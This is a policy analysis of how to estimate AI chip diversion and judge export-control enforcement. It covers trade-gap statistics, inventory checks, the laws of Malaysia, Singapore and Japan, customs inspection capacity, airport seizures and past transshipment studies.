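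TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese figures for graphics processors sent to Malaysia, worth $4.877 billion in 2024 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025. The gap equals 28 per cent of that sixteen-month total, and would be a smaller share of the total for 2024 and 2025. The inflow is also uncertain. For Taiwan's exports of "computer systems" to Malaysia in March 2025, TrendForce gives $2.401 billion and Tom's Hardware gives $1.874 billion, though both cite the same Taiwanese trade agency.

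Fisman and Wei's approach suggests a better test than the raw gap. If smuggling causes the gap, it should be larger for controlled servers than for uncontrolled computers that Malaysia also makes. It should also widen after Washington tightens a control and narrow after Malaysia enforces one, such as the permit requirement it introduced in 2025. Errors in recording origin are less likely to produce this whole pattern than to produce a gap alone.

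### Reading individual shipments

Some customs records list individual shipments, which can reveal routes that national totals obscure. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. Separately, Chinese government records showed that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

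These numbers are small. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server, and the 50 together were worth about as much as the 72 servers that Malaysian customs held in June 2026. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, which excludes any that smugglers labeled "computer parts", and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Shipment records are therefore useful for finding firms and routes but not for ranking countries, because countries whose records researchers can obtain will look worse than those that keep them closed.

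### Chips imported minus chips found

The inventory method starts from a company or site:

unexplained chips = chips imported − chips found − chips accounted for elsewhere

Megaspeed is the best-known example. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors from its founding in 2023 to November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, and Nvidia catalogued equipment at its sites equivalent to some 86,000. The difference is 50,000, or 37 per cent of the imports. These figures come from press reports about a company under investigation, and the gap does not prove diversion. The third term in the formula is unknown. Chips could be in a warehouse, on a ship, at a site that nobody visited, or with a lawful buyer. If a company imports 10,000 chips a month and takes three months to install them, 30,000 will be awaiting installation at any time, even with no diversion. Epoch AI therefore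 estimates that between zero and 50,000 chips were diverted.

Chips can also be diverted soon after a count has found them all in place. Grunewald and Fist describe an investigation by The Information in which a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company and rented data-centre space to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff inspected them. Some weeks later the chips went to China. An inspector who came during those weeks would have found no gap, so the method needs repeated visits.

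Scaling this up to a country is hard because the error in the import and data-centre totals can exceed the difference between them. Suppose a country imported 500,000 chips and its data centres hold 450,000, and each figure has a standard error of 10 per cent. The gap is 50,000, but its standard error is about 67,000, so the data are compatible with no diversion. With a registry like the one CNAS proposed, an inspector could look for particular chips instead of comparing totals.

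### Getting a figure for one country

Only mirror statistics readily give a figure for each country, since most governments publish trade data in a common format. An assessor can calculate the same gap for Malaysia, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates without waiting for an indictment in any of them. For total imports, the denominator in a diversion rate, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an AI Chip Imports explorer, launched in October 2026, that estimates national shares of compute from customs records. Those records have the same classification problems.

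The figure is only a rough guide. For Malaysia, the evidence indicates that diversion probably came to billions of dollars over two years, or at least high hundreds of millions. It is not enough to rank Malaysia against a neighbour with a gap of similar size, particularly if only one of them assembles servers. Changes within one country are more reliable, because its coding habits and factories change more slowly than smugglers' incentives. Confidence should rise if an inventory gap or a set of prosecutions points to the same country and period, provided that the evidence does not come from the same few newspaper stories.

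Assessors also can't use case totals to test whether past prosecutions are a good indicator of enforcement, because both are based on prosecutions and will agree whether or not the indicator is accurate. Estimates based on trade gaps avoid this problem.

The leakage rate is the number of diverted chips divided by the inflow. It depends on the number of attempts as well as on enforcement, so even a perfect figure for diverted chips would not measure enforcement directly. A leakage rate of 10 per cent could mean that people tried to divert 10 per cent of the chips and nobody stopped them, or that they tried to divert 40 per cent and officials stopped three-quarters of the attempts. To tell these apart, an assessor has to compare countries where the demand for diversion is similar, or find separate evidence of how many attempts took place.

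## The laws a country has to work with

Legal power is the easiest to check of the four factors in interdiction probability, because governments publish their statutes. It is also easy to misjudge, because a strategic trade law can require permits, authorize searches and set prison terms without covering AI chips.

Many of these laws grew out of efforts to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to control goods and technology that could help someone build such weapons, as the Malaysian business association MASSA explains in *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010*. Governments report on their compliance to a UN committee, which might serve as a model for agreements on AI. The resolution does not cover ordinary commercial computing, so a state can comply fully and still have no legal ground to stop a server bound for a Chinese AI company.

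Governments also tend to copy their lists of controlled goods from four international regimes, including the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods. American chip controls cover items that these regimes leave out, so a country that only follows the regimes will not control most of what the United States controls, except where a chip or server meets an older entry. According to CSIS, adding an item to the Wassenaar list requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years.

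### What to look for in the statutes

For each of these questions, the answer has to hold for AI chips in particular:

1. Must a seller get a permit to send a chip abroad, even one that was made elsewhere and has been in the country for years?
2. Do the rules cover goods that only pass through, in transit or transshipment, including goods in free zones?
3. Do they cover brokering, in which someone arranges a sale between two other countries and the goods never arrive?
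4. Is there a catch-all clause, which controls goods that are on no list, and which uses or buyers trigger it?
5. Can a minister list goods that the international regimes omit, without waiting for a new act of parliament?
6. Can officers search for goods and seize them on suspicion, before a court convicts anyone?
7. How large are the penalties compared with the profit from a shipment?
8. Must data centres tell the state which chips they hold and who uses them?

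A "no" to the first question can make a "yes" to the sixth worthless, because powers of seizure usually depend on an offence.

### Malaysia

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act came into force in April 2011. The *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (Parliament of Malaysia, 2010) covered export, transshipment, transit and brokering. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry requires a special permit for any item, listed or not, that is going to a "restricted" end user named in a government order. The strategic trade controller, who runs the system, can also declare further items subject to control. In September 2025 the ministry announced such a directive for goods usable in nuclear weapons or missiles.

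The ordinary list follows the international regimes, and Malaysia added a rule for AI chips only under American pressure. Since July 2025, anyone sending high-performance chips of US origin out of the country has needed a permit, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Before then, officers probably had no grounds to hold a server unless it matched an older entry on the list or its papers were false. Epoch AI estimates a $3.2 billion gap in server trade across 2024 and 2025, but the permit rule was in force for only the last six months of that period. Much of that trade may therefore have broken American law but not Malaysian law.

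The phrase "US origin" is also ambiguous, because customs officers treat a server built in Taiwan as Taiwanese even though it falls under US controls. If Malaysia used the customs meaning, the permit would not cover most of the servers that matter. The phrase presumably means chips of American design, but an assessor should check the wording of the order.

Malaysia controls chip exports but doesn't require a licence to import chips. It also doesn't require data centres to disclose their end users. Teoh reports an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The closest thing to a rule comes from Nvidia, which asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers and limits Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services.

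The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, described this gap in November 2026, when reporters asked about Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of Megaspeed. He said there is no obvious law under which to investigate such a company if it buys chips for its own data centres. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the government is considering a law that would require applicants to build data centres to disclose the operator, the location and the number of graphics processors. Inspectors could then check racks against that record, which would help with physical diversion. The law would do less about remote use unless operators also had to name their customers.

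Johari also said that data centres should comply with the new American restrictions (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The next day, a deputy minister announced a review, under domestic law, of whether chips brought into Malaysia had been re-exported and whether those shipments were lawful (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). Permit records can show which chips left lawfully, but to find the others, officials have to work out which chips came in. Import licence records would have given them a starting point.

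### Singapore

The *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2002), in force since January 2003, requires a permit to export listed goods from Singapore, transship them or bring them through in transit. The category depends on the paperwork. A server that a Singaporean company receives and sends on counts as an export, while one that changes planes under a single airway bill naming no recipient in Singapore counts as a transshipment.

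Controls on transshipment are looser. In Singapore, listed goods need a transshipment permit only if they appear on a separate transshipment list, stay in a free trade zone for more than 21 days by air or 45 days by sea, or have a suspected link to weapons of mass destruction, according to a Singapore Customs official's slides, *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls* (Feroz, 2025). A diverter may therefore face fewer controls by naming no local recipient.

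The minister can list any goods that have both a military and a non-military use. AI chips seem to qualify, since BIS justified its own controls on military grounds. Singapore could therefore probably control them without a new act, but it has chosen to follow the regimes instead. Its list in force since December 2025 is based on the Wassenaar munitions list and the European Union's dual-use list. A server needs a permit if its specifications meet an entry on Singapore's list, which an assessor has to check model by model.

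The catch-all clause is strict but narrow. It applies to anyone who has reasonable grounds to suspect that goods will be used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles that can deliver them. Selling chips to a buyer who wants to train a commercial language model does not trigger it.

Brokering is probably the most important gap in Singapore's laws, because the vast majority of chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, according to the prime minister, Lawrence Wong. Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, but only 1 per cent of its chips are used there, according to 2025 figures in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Export and transit rules cannot cover chips that never enter Singapore, but a brokering rule could. Singapore's brokering order (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019) covers only certain weapons, ammunition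 and explosives, and related technology, so someone in Singapore does not have to register under it to arrange the sale of servers from Taiwan to China.

Officers have broad powers once goods fall under the Act. They can search premises with a warrant, or without one if evidence might disappear before they get it. They can board any aircraft or vessel, order it to stay and seize goods. These powers expressly extend to free trade zones. A court can order forfeiture even if nobody has been charged. All of this requires a suspected offence under the Act, so none of it applies to a server that needs no permit.

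For a first offence, the maximum fine is S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater, and the maximum prison term is two years. Thompson's work on smuggling gives a deterrence threshold of gain ÷ (gain + loss), the chance of being caught above which smuggling is unprofitable on average. Suppose a diverter buys a server for 100 and sells it in China for 150 to 200, in line with Epoch AI's black-market prices. A diverter who succeeds gains 50 to 100, and one who is caught and fined the maximum loses the server and 300 more, a total of 400. Smuggling is then unprofitable if the chance of being caught and fined the maximum is above 11 per cent at the lower resale price, or 20 per cent at the higher one.

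Singapore Customs can also settle some offences without a trial for up to S$10,000 each, according to its *Strategic Goods Control Overview*. That sum is a few per cent of the price of an eight-chip server. If officials seized the server and settled the offence this way, the threshold would rise to between 33 and 50 per cent. The statutory maximum penalty is therefore a poor guide unless an assessor also knows which penalty offenders usually receive.

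The Act has no provision on data centres, and selling a server to a Chinese-owned company within Singapore is not an export. The Act also limits what officials can tell investigators abroad. Without a company's consent, they can pass information it provided under the Act to a foreign authority only for an offence involving strategic goods or items usable for weapons of mass destruction. An American inquiry into a server that is not on Singapore's list would not appear to qualify.

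In February 2025 a minister told parliament that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, and counted the American chip rules among them. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025) adds that customs officers help foreign investigators as far as the law permits. In April 2025 Singapore Customs promised, in a circular to traders titled *Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies* (2025), to act against companies that use fraud or dishonesty to evade export controls that apply to them.

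This makes fraud law the main substitute for a chip control. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in cases reportedly linked to restricted Nvidia chips, according to WorldECR (2025), a trade publication on export controls. A diverter risks prosecution for lying to a supplier about the end user, but may break no Singaporean law if nobody asks who the buyer is.

By November 2026 the government was offering more help, though Lawrence Wong repeated that Singapore does not enforce other countries' controls. He promised "clear and firm" action against businesses that use Singapore to get round those controls, and said it could facilitate American checks on companies there. BIS had already carried out such a check at Megaspeed in June 2025.

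### Japan

Even close American allies such as Japan face these limits, though CSIS finds that allies can generally put unilateral controls on listed goods, including AI chips. Japan used this power in 2023 to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

Other Japanese powers are much narrower than American ones. Japan's list of restricted end users contains only entities linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, and its catch-all controls have similar limits. Japan has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so its controls do not cover products made abroad with Japanese technology. The United States has also generally presumed that it will refuse licences for controlled chips going to China, while Reuters reported in 2023 that Japan would not apply such a presumption to its equipment controls.

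| | Malaysia | Singapore | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to list goods outside the regimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use of that power for chips or chipmaking | US-origin AI chips, 2025 | None; the list follows the regimes | Chipmaking equipment, 2023 |
| What brings unlisted goods under control | A restricted buyer, or a directive | Weapons of mass destruction and missiles | Weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |

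All three governments can control AI chips by adding them to a list. None of the catch-all clauses would clearly stop a chip going to a commercial Chinese laboratory, so the list is more important. The lack of worldwide reach matters less for a hub than for a country that makes the technology, because the hub's task is to control goods on its own territory.

### How well the law predicts enforcement

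Officials need some legal ground to stop a shipment, but it need not be a strategic trade law. Suppose a country has no chip control but can hold any shipment with false papers, and 60 per cent of diverters use false papers. Its legal factor is then 0.6. With the other factors from the earlier worked example, officials would stop about 1,150 of 20,000 diverted chips. A complete chip control would raise that to 1,920, and more than 18,000 would still get through. The law limits how many diverted chips officials can stop, but most of the difference between countries with similar laws comes from the other factors.

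Comparing countries by their laws can even suggest, wrongly, that export controls lead to more diversion. Malaysia was the second country in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to adopt an export control law, according to MASSA, and Singapore's was already in force. Both are also among the five countries to which BIS extended its licence requirement in November 2026. Large trading hubs have more reason to adopt controls and also more goods to divert, so early laws and high diversion can occur together. A simple comparison would also associate Malaysia's permit with more diversion, because Malaysia introduced it after allegations of smuggling.

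There is some evidence that a new control changes trade without achieving its purpose. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences to export fluorinated polyimide, hydrogen fluoride and related chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms then legally moved production of the chemicals to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS. Similarly, the United States for years blocked sales of advanced chips to customers openly tied to China's military but allowed sales to commercial buyers, and shell companies bought chips on the military's behalf. In both cases trade shifted to channels the law did not cover, as it did in the Philippine customs reform that Yang studied.

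Malaysia's permit offers a more direct test because it began on a known date and applies to specific goods. If the permit works, the gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records should narrow. But the permit also gave exporters a new reason to describe servers as something else, which could widen the gap even if fewer servers left. China's recorded imports of servers from Malaysia would be a better measure, though a fall might mean only that diverters had switched to another country.

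Enforcement also depends on a country's willingness to act, not only on its statutes, as the Japanese and Dutch delays over chipmaking equipment showed. Singapore let BIS inspect Megaspeed even though its strategic goods law has no provision on data centres. For this reason, the Peddling Peril Index, which ranks 200 countries and territories by the quality of their strategic trade controls, scores legislation separately from enforcement.

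The law is therefore most useful to an assessor for identifying countries that lack the legal power to control AI chips. Once a law covers the chips, differences in its wording or penalties are a poor guide to how many shipments officials will stop. A recent change in the law deserves more attention than an old statute, particularly if it names AI chips and the government has since used it to refuse a permit or hold a shipment.

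## Customs and inspection capacity

Once a law covers AI chips, officers still have to find a server among thousands of ordinary shipments, recognise it and hold it. Most of this work falls to customs, where few officers specialise in strategic goods. Customs officers also collect duties and search for drugs and counterfeits, and port operators press them to keep cargo moving.

### How customs finds a server

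An exporter or its agent files a declaration that describes the goods and gives a product code, a value and the names of the sender and recipient. Osborne's (2023) *Handbook of best practices for strategic trade control enforcement at ports*, a guide from King's College London, divides the screening of declarations into three steps. Officers identify the goods, check whether the law controls them, and check whether the trader has the necessary licence. If the licence is missing, they should detain the goods.

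All three steps depend on the description. The product code helps little because it cannot by itself distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops, as Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out. An officer may therefore be unsure whether a server is controlled even when the declaration is honest, and a false declaration can make the shipment look like something that needs no licence.

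Large ports receive too many declarations to inspect every shipment, so customs services score shipments for risk. A risk profile combines facts about the goods, the end user, the exporter's record and the chance of diversion. Osborne recommends that a licensing body or central customs office compile the profile, because a single port lacks the information. Several of the handbook's warning signs apply to the chip trade: a first-time exporter, a trading company as the recipient, an order too large for the buyer's budget, an agent who presses for quick release, and insurance costs that don't match the declared goods. Chinese sellers have told reporters that smugglers relabel chips as tea or toys, according to Grunewald and Fist. A shipment declared as tea and insured for $400,000 should stand out, but only if customs receives the insurance figure and compares it with the description.

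How well customs officers score consignments for risk can matter more than how many they inspect. Suppose a million consignments leave an airport in a year, 200 of them contain diverted servers, and officers open 1 per cent of the total. If they choose at random, they will open about two of the diverted consignments. If their scoring makes a diverted consignment 20 times as likely as an average one to be chosen, they will open about 40 with the same number of inspections.

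An officer who opens the box has to identify the contents. Osborne considers X-ray scanning relatively ineffective for strategic goods because the image cannot distinguish, for example, a controlled pump from an uncontrolled one. A scan might show that a box declared as "components" holds complete servers, but it probably would not show which chips are inside. The officer needs the model name and a list of controlled models, or an expert to call. According to Osborne, a better-trained officer can give a quick opinion while the shipment waits, or the licensing authority can provide a full technical rating, which takes longer and can support a prosecution.

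Osborne adds that the law should protect inspectors from liability for any delay or damage they cause. Without that protection, an officer who is unsure about a valuable shipment has a personal reason to release it.

### Goods in transit and in free zones

Goods that only pass through a country are harder to check, even where the law covers them. The sender and recipient are both abroad, so officers can't visit them or check their accounts, and the only local party may be a freight company. Since the state collects no duty on the goods, customs has little financial reason to question the declared value. Many customs services concentrate on imports, especially those that bring in revenue, such as alcohol and tobacco.

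Private companies may run the terminal, and they profit from fast handling. Osborne advises governments to write access to cargo areas and cargo data into their contracts with these companies. Trusted-trader schemes let companies with good compliance records skip some checks so that officers can concentrate on riskier traders, but a diverter who ships through a trusted forwarder might also face fewer checks.

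### Malaysia's airport seizures

On 5 June 2026, customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth RM52.9 million (about $13 million), in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport. The paperwork described them as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). On 15 October, officers found 30 more servers in the same zone, worth RM49.5 million (about $12 million) and described as "electronic components" (AsiaOne, *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*, 2026). Both shipments were bound for another Asian country without the permit that Malaysia has required since July 2025.

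These seizures are good evidence that Malaysia can stop a shipment. The law covered the goods, and officers opened boxes with unremarkable descriptions, recognised the contents and confiscated them. They did this in a free zone, where a diverter might expect light checks. It is unclear from the reports why officers chose these boxes. Selection based on Malaysia's own data would be much stronger evidence of good risk scoring than a tip from abroad, which would show little about it. The June investigation may also have led officers to the October shipment, since customs suspects the same network in both cases.

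That network apparently returned to the same airport four months after losing $13 million of goods. It may have had no better route, or it may have accepted the risk because losing goods deters a smuggler much less than losing them and also paying a large fine. Customs links at least five cases to the network, with seizures totaling more than RM100 million. The June and October seizures alone come to RM102.4 million, so the total gives little idea of the size of the others.

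Fortune reports that the October shipment came from another Asian country, which Malaysian officials did not name. If the boxes already carried the false description when they left, export officers there may have missed the servers.

Together the two seizures, both in 2026, were worth about $25 million. Malaysian and Chinese records of their server trade in 2024 and 2025 differ by $3.2 billion. If that gap was all diverted servers, and the same amount got through in 2026 as in an average year of that period, the seizures would equal about 1.5 per cent of attempted diversion by value. With the lower figure of $1.3 billion, which allows for black-market markups, the share would be just under 4 per cent.

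Neither percentage measures the probability that customs will intercept a diverted shipment. Diversion may have fallen after Malaysia introduced the permit, or customs may have made seizures it did not announce. The two figures may also describe different goods, because servers made elsewhere that passed through Kuala Lumpur might never have appeared in the gap. Still, the comparison shows that seizures would have to be many times larger to account for more than a small part of a trade that size.

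### What to ask a customs service for

An assessor who can question officials should ask for figures on each factor in the probability of interdiction, separately for each major airport and port.

| What to ask for | What it helps to estimate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outbound consignments opened, and share of transit consignments opened | Chance of seeing | Most inspections may target parcels or drugs |
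| Results of random inspections | Number of attempted diversions | Officers may not recognise a server they have opened |
| Number of officers trained to identify strategic goods, and the time an expert takes to answer | Chance of recognising | Training may cover only weapons materials |
| Whether the customs system checks declarations against permits and refusals | Chance of seeing | A false description leaves nothing to match |
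| Checks of declared value against weight, insurance and usual prices | Chance of seeing | The checks may apply only to imports |
| Number of suspicious consignments held, and the number later released | Chance of acting | Officials may not record informal releases |

**Inspection rates.** A combined rate for all trade is of little use, because frequent import inspections can hide a near-zero rate for transit. Thompson's American figures, for instance, are for vehicles entering from Mexico. Inspections for other purposes still count if officers open boxes that could hold chips. Five days after the June seizure, officers at Kuala Lumpur airport found vape liquid laced with methamphetamine inside the casings of computer equipment bound for a neighbouring country. Officers who open computers to look for drugs might also notice an undeclared server.

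Random inspections can show roughly how many attempts there are to divert chips, which trade gaps and prosecutions cannot. If officers at an airport that handles a million consignments a year open 10,000 at random and find diverted servers in two, the best estimate is 200 such consignments a year. With so few finds, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 720. If they find none, the true number is probably below 300. Even a rough range would help distinguish a country with few attempts from one that misses many.

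Osborne warns that weapons are easy to recognise but dual-use goods are much harder, and that staff need regular retraining as the rules change. The World Customs Organization runs courses on enforcing strategic trade controls. WCO News' *Compliance and Enforcement* lists Malaysia among 13 countries that hosted national workshops, and reports that accredited trainers in 14 members ran their own courses. Attending a course is weak evidence that officers would recognise AI chips. An assessor could learn more by showing officers photographs of several servers and asking which need a permit.

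Global Partnership's *Where there's a will, there's a way* describes the Strategic Trade Atlas, which shows a country's main imports, exports and trading partners under the product codes associated with strategic goods. Customs can use the Atlas to tailor training and choose companies to audit. In a country such as Malaysia, customs would need to check whether the selected codes include servers.

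**Links with the licensing office.** In the British system that Osborne describes, the licensing authority tells customs about refusals so that officers can watch for a company that tries to export the item anyway. British departments also meet every two weeks to discuss current cases. An automatic link between the licensing office and customs catches exporters who declare a server honestly but forget the permit. It would not have flagged either Malaysian shipment based on the shipment's description, though it could have flagged a company that had already been refused a permit.

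Each server in the October seizure was worth about $400,000, more than twice the June average. If one weighed 130 kilograms, roughly the weight of an eight-chip Nvidia machine, it was worth about $3,000 a kilogram. A smuggler who declares the true value may attract attention, and one who declares a normal price for components risks a mismatch with insurance or payment records. Customs benefits only if it compares declared values with weights and with those records for exports and goods in transit.

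Some customs services will decline to disclose the scoring rules they use to target shipments. This is not a sign of weakness. Osborne advises governments to keep their targeting methods secret, even from partner countries, because smugglers learn from patterns. Totals from past years reveal much less, so an assessor can reasonably ask for them in confidence.

Osborne also recommends audits after shipment, because officers can then study a company's records without holding up its cargo. An audit usually comes too late to stop the chip shipments it uncovers, but it can help officers assess the risk of the next one.

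### Logistics and trade-facilitation scores

Assessors who cannot get these answers may turn to published rankings. The best known is the World Bank's Logistics Performance Index (LPI), which includes a score for customs. Until 2023 the score came from a survey in which logistics professionals rated countries from 1 to 5 on the efficiency of customs clearance. The World Bank defined efficiency as the "speed, simplicity and predictability of formalities", so a customs service that let every server through without inspection could score very well.

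An older edition of the Logistics Performance Index also asked about inspections. The UN report *Logistics performance index in the Arab region* (ESCWA, 2017) lists physical inspection and repeated inspection of import shipments under the customs component. Because the index measures efficiency, more inspection presumably lowers a country's score. The question was also about imports, while diverted chips are leaving the country.

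The scores are imprecise even as measures of speed. In the 2023 edition, 652 professionals made 4,090 assessments of 139 economies, or about 29 per economy. If individual ratings of a country typically differ from its average by one point, the scores of two countries with 29 ratings each must be about half a point apart before the difference is unlikely to be chance.

The World Bank has since replaced the survey with a version based on hundreds of millions of tracking records for ships, air cargo and post, described in *Logistics Performance Indicators (LPI) 2.0* (Wiederer, Ulybina and Herrera Dappe, 2026). Its six core indicators count trading partners and measure how long imports wait and how long deliveries take. None of them measures inspection or the control of exports. The new version has no overall ranking, so a country's "LPI rank" for 2024 is either its rank on one of the 21 indicators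 or a mistake.

Airport waiting times range from 0.30 days (about seven hours) in Singapore to 12.1 days in Algeria, according to PortCalls' *World Bank launches logistics performance evaluation tool*. PortCalls also names Malaysia among the developing economies that perform well because they have become regional hubs. A wait can be short because customs does little, or because it has good data and chooses its inspections before the plane lands, which would help to catch diverters. Long waits can come from careful inspection or a broken computer system, and the World Bank attributes them to weak automation and poor risk management as well as cumbersome inspection. An assessor therefore can't treat a short wait alone as a good or bad sign.

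Compliance with the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement also doesn't show that customs looks for AI chips. Under the agreement, customs should select goods for control, including goods in transit, according to risk. According to the checklist in UNCTAD's *Getting Down to Business*, a UN guide to the agreement, a rule that requires officers to inspect low-risk consignments is inconsistent with the agreement unless officers choose those consignments at random. A country can pass this test by scoring risk only for drugs and unpaid duties, without looking for servers. The agreement does allow random inspections, which would help an assessor most.

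Logistics indices are more useful for estimating exposure to diversion than for measuring enforcement. Fast, well-connected airports attract legitimate server traffic and probably diverters too. An assessor who uses a logistics score to measure enforcement may therefore give the highest marks to the places most exposed to diversion.

### The United States

US customs officers can inspect servers that leave American ports. They had that chance in the alleged Gatekeeper scheme, in which people relabelled chips in American warehouses. For servers that travel directly from Taiwan to Southeast Asia, BIS has to rely on companies, foreign governments and its own staff abroad.

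Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony to Congress by the head of BIS, put the enforcement unit's budget at $122 million for fiscal year 2026, with 299 positions. The unit had 25 officials stationed overseas. It enforces controls on everything BIS regulates, from machine tools to software. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, so the overseas number has grown quickly. Grunewald and Fist's finding that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia dates from that time and may no longer hold. Inside the United States, most BIS field offices had about 10 to 12 agents, a former senior agent said in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025).

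The enforcement budget is small compared with the trade. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, more than the whole enforcement budget for 2026. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that staff had more cases and leads than they could handle and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". He had reason to stress a shortage because he was asking for money. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that BIS had no long-term plan for working out what staff it needs, so the agency's estimate of the shortage has a weak basis.

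For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested $301 million for enforcement, 669 positions and 65 officials overseas, compared with a plan for 30 officers abroad in 2026. Requests are a poor guide to what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will get. For 2026 the administration requested $303 million for the whole bureau, and Congress approved $235 million, according to Torres (2026), a trade lawyer. A Senate bill for 2027 would give the bureau $414.2 million of the $450 million requested, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, but the bill was still a committee draft on 12 November 2026.

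Kessler reported that BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but the number of people who can follow a lead did not grow in proportion. One large case can transform an annual total, as BIS's $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials did. Comparing countries by fines would therefore mostly measure the size of the companies that each government happened to catch.

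The shortage also affects enforcement in other countries. Osborne lists information from international partners among the reasons to open a shipment, and the United States is well placed to supply it because its companies design the chips. If BIS takes too long to pass on a lead about a server bound for Kuala Lumpur, Malaysian customs loses one of its better chances to find the shipment in time.

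## Transshipment history

Assessors who can't get inspection figures from customs often look at whether smugglers have used the country as a transit point before. Journalists, prosecutors and researchers have named many such countries, and some American laws single out destinations with a record of diversion. Assessors who rely on this history assume that smuggling routes last. A route might last because the country has frequent flights, many traders and an open border with the goods' destination, or because its officials rarely stop anything. The first three factors increase the country's exposure to smuggling, but only the officials' failures bear on its enforcement capacity.

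### Hong Kong and Chinese tariffs

Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2007), in *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion*, tested whether traders used a hub to avoid paying duty. Between 1996 and 2001, about 23 per cent of what 29 exporting countries sold to mainland China went through Hong Kong. The mainland charged the same tariff whichever way the goods came, so the detour brought no legal tax advantage. For about 4,600 products a year, the three economists calculated a share and compared it with the product's tariff:

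share through Hong Kong = exports via Hong Kong ÷ (exports via Hong Kong + direct exports)

Within an industry, for each percentage point added to a product's tariff, the share of its trade that went through Hong Kong was 0.29 points higher on average. At the average tariff of 19 per cent, that comes to about 5.5 points, or almost a quarter of the trade through Hong Kong. This estimate compares different products, which may differ in ways other than their tariffs. When the economists compared each product only with itself over time, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.17 points, which would put evasion at 9 to 14 per cent of the trade through Hong Kong.

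Tariffs and the detour were not linked for products that nearly always entered China duty-free under legal exemptions, where traders had little duty to evade. At the highest tariffs, the share of goods taking the detour rose more slowly, possibly because some traders switched to outright smuggling, which leaves no record. The same method could miss chip smuggling, since a ban gives smugglers even more reason than a high tariff to avoid official records.

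The paper's method relies on Hong Kong's customs service having recorded the goods honestly and accurately. The evasion took place at the mainland border, where some officials must have been open to corruption. Hong Kong's large role in evasion therefore reflected its location and middlemen. Chips differ in that a hub whose law covers them has its own reason to stop them from leaving.

The economists' earlier draft, *Offshoring Tariff Evasion* (Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, 2005), ran the same test on Singapore with data from 1999 to 2001. The two hubs tended to handle the same kinds of products, but a product's tariff had no relationship with the share of it that went through Singapore. The draft suggests that Singapore's reputation for low corruption put evaders off. Distance could also explain the result, since Singapore, unlike Hong Kong, is not next to the mainland. The 2007 version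 leaves the comparison out. Singapore's clean record on tariffs did not predict its place in the chip trade. A chip diverter can rely on false end-user papers or a broker's contract and may never need to bribe a border officer.

### Sanctioned goods bound for Russia

The sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 are a better test of prediction, because smugglers needed new routes at short notice. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) examines monthly exports from the European Union and the United Kingdom between 2017 and 2023. It focuses on Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, which are in a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross from them into Russia with few checks.

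The study simultaneously compares exports to these three countries with exports to the rest of the world, the months after the sanctions with the months before, and sanctioned goods with other goods. A general boom in Armenia or a worldwide rise in demand for one product therefore can't produce the result. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by roughly 25 to 45 per cent more than exports of other goods. The three countries' own exports of sanctioned goods to Russia more than tripled relative to other goods.

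The new routes appeared within two to four months. Before March 2022, trade in sanctioned goods had followed the same trend as trade in other goods, and the three countries' recorded imports had roughly matched what European exporters reported sending them. An assessor who searched those records in January 2022 would have found no sign of the coming diversion. Older lists of hubs would have helped a little. In 2007, Fisman and colleagues named Armenia among the world's prominent hubs, along with Singapore, Cyprus and Fiji, but not Kazakhstan or the Kyrgyz Republic. Membership of the customs union was a much better clue than past diversion.

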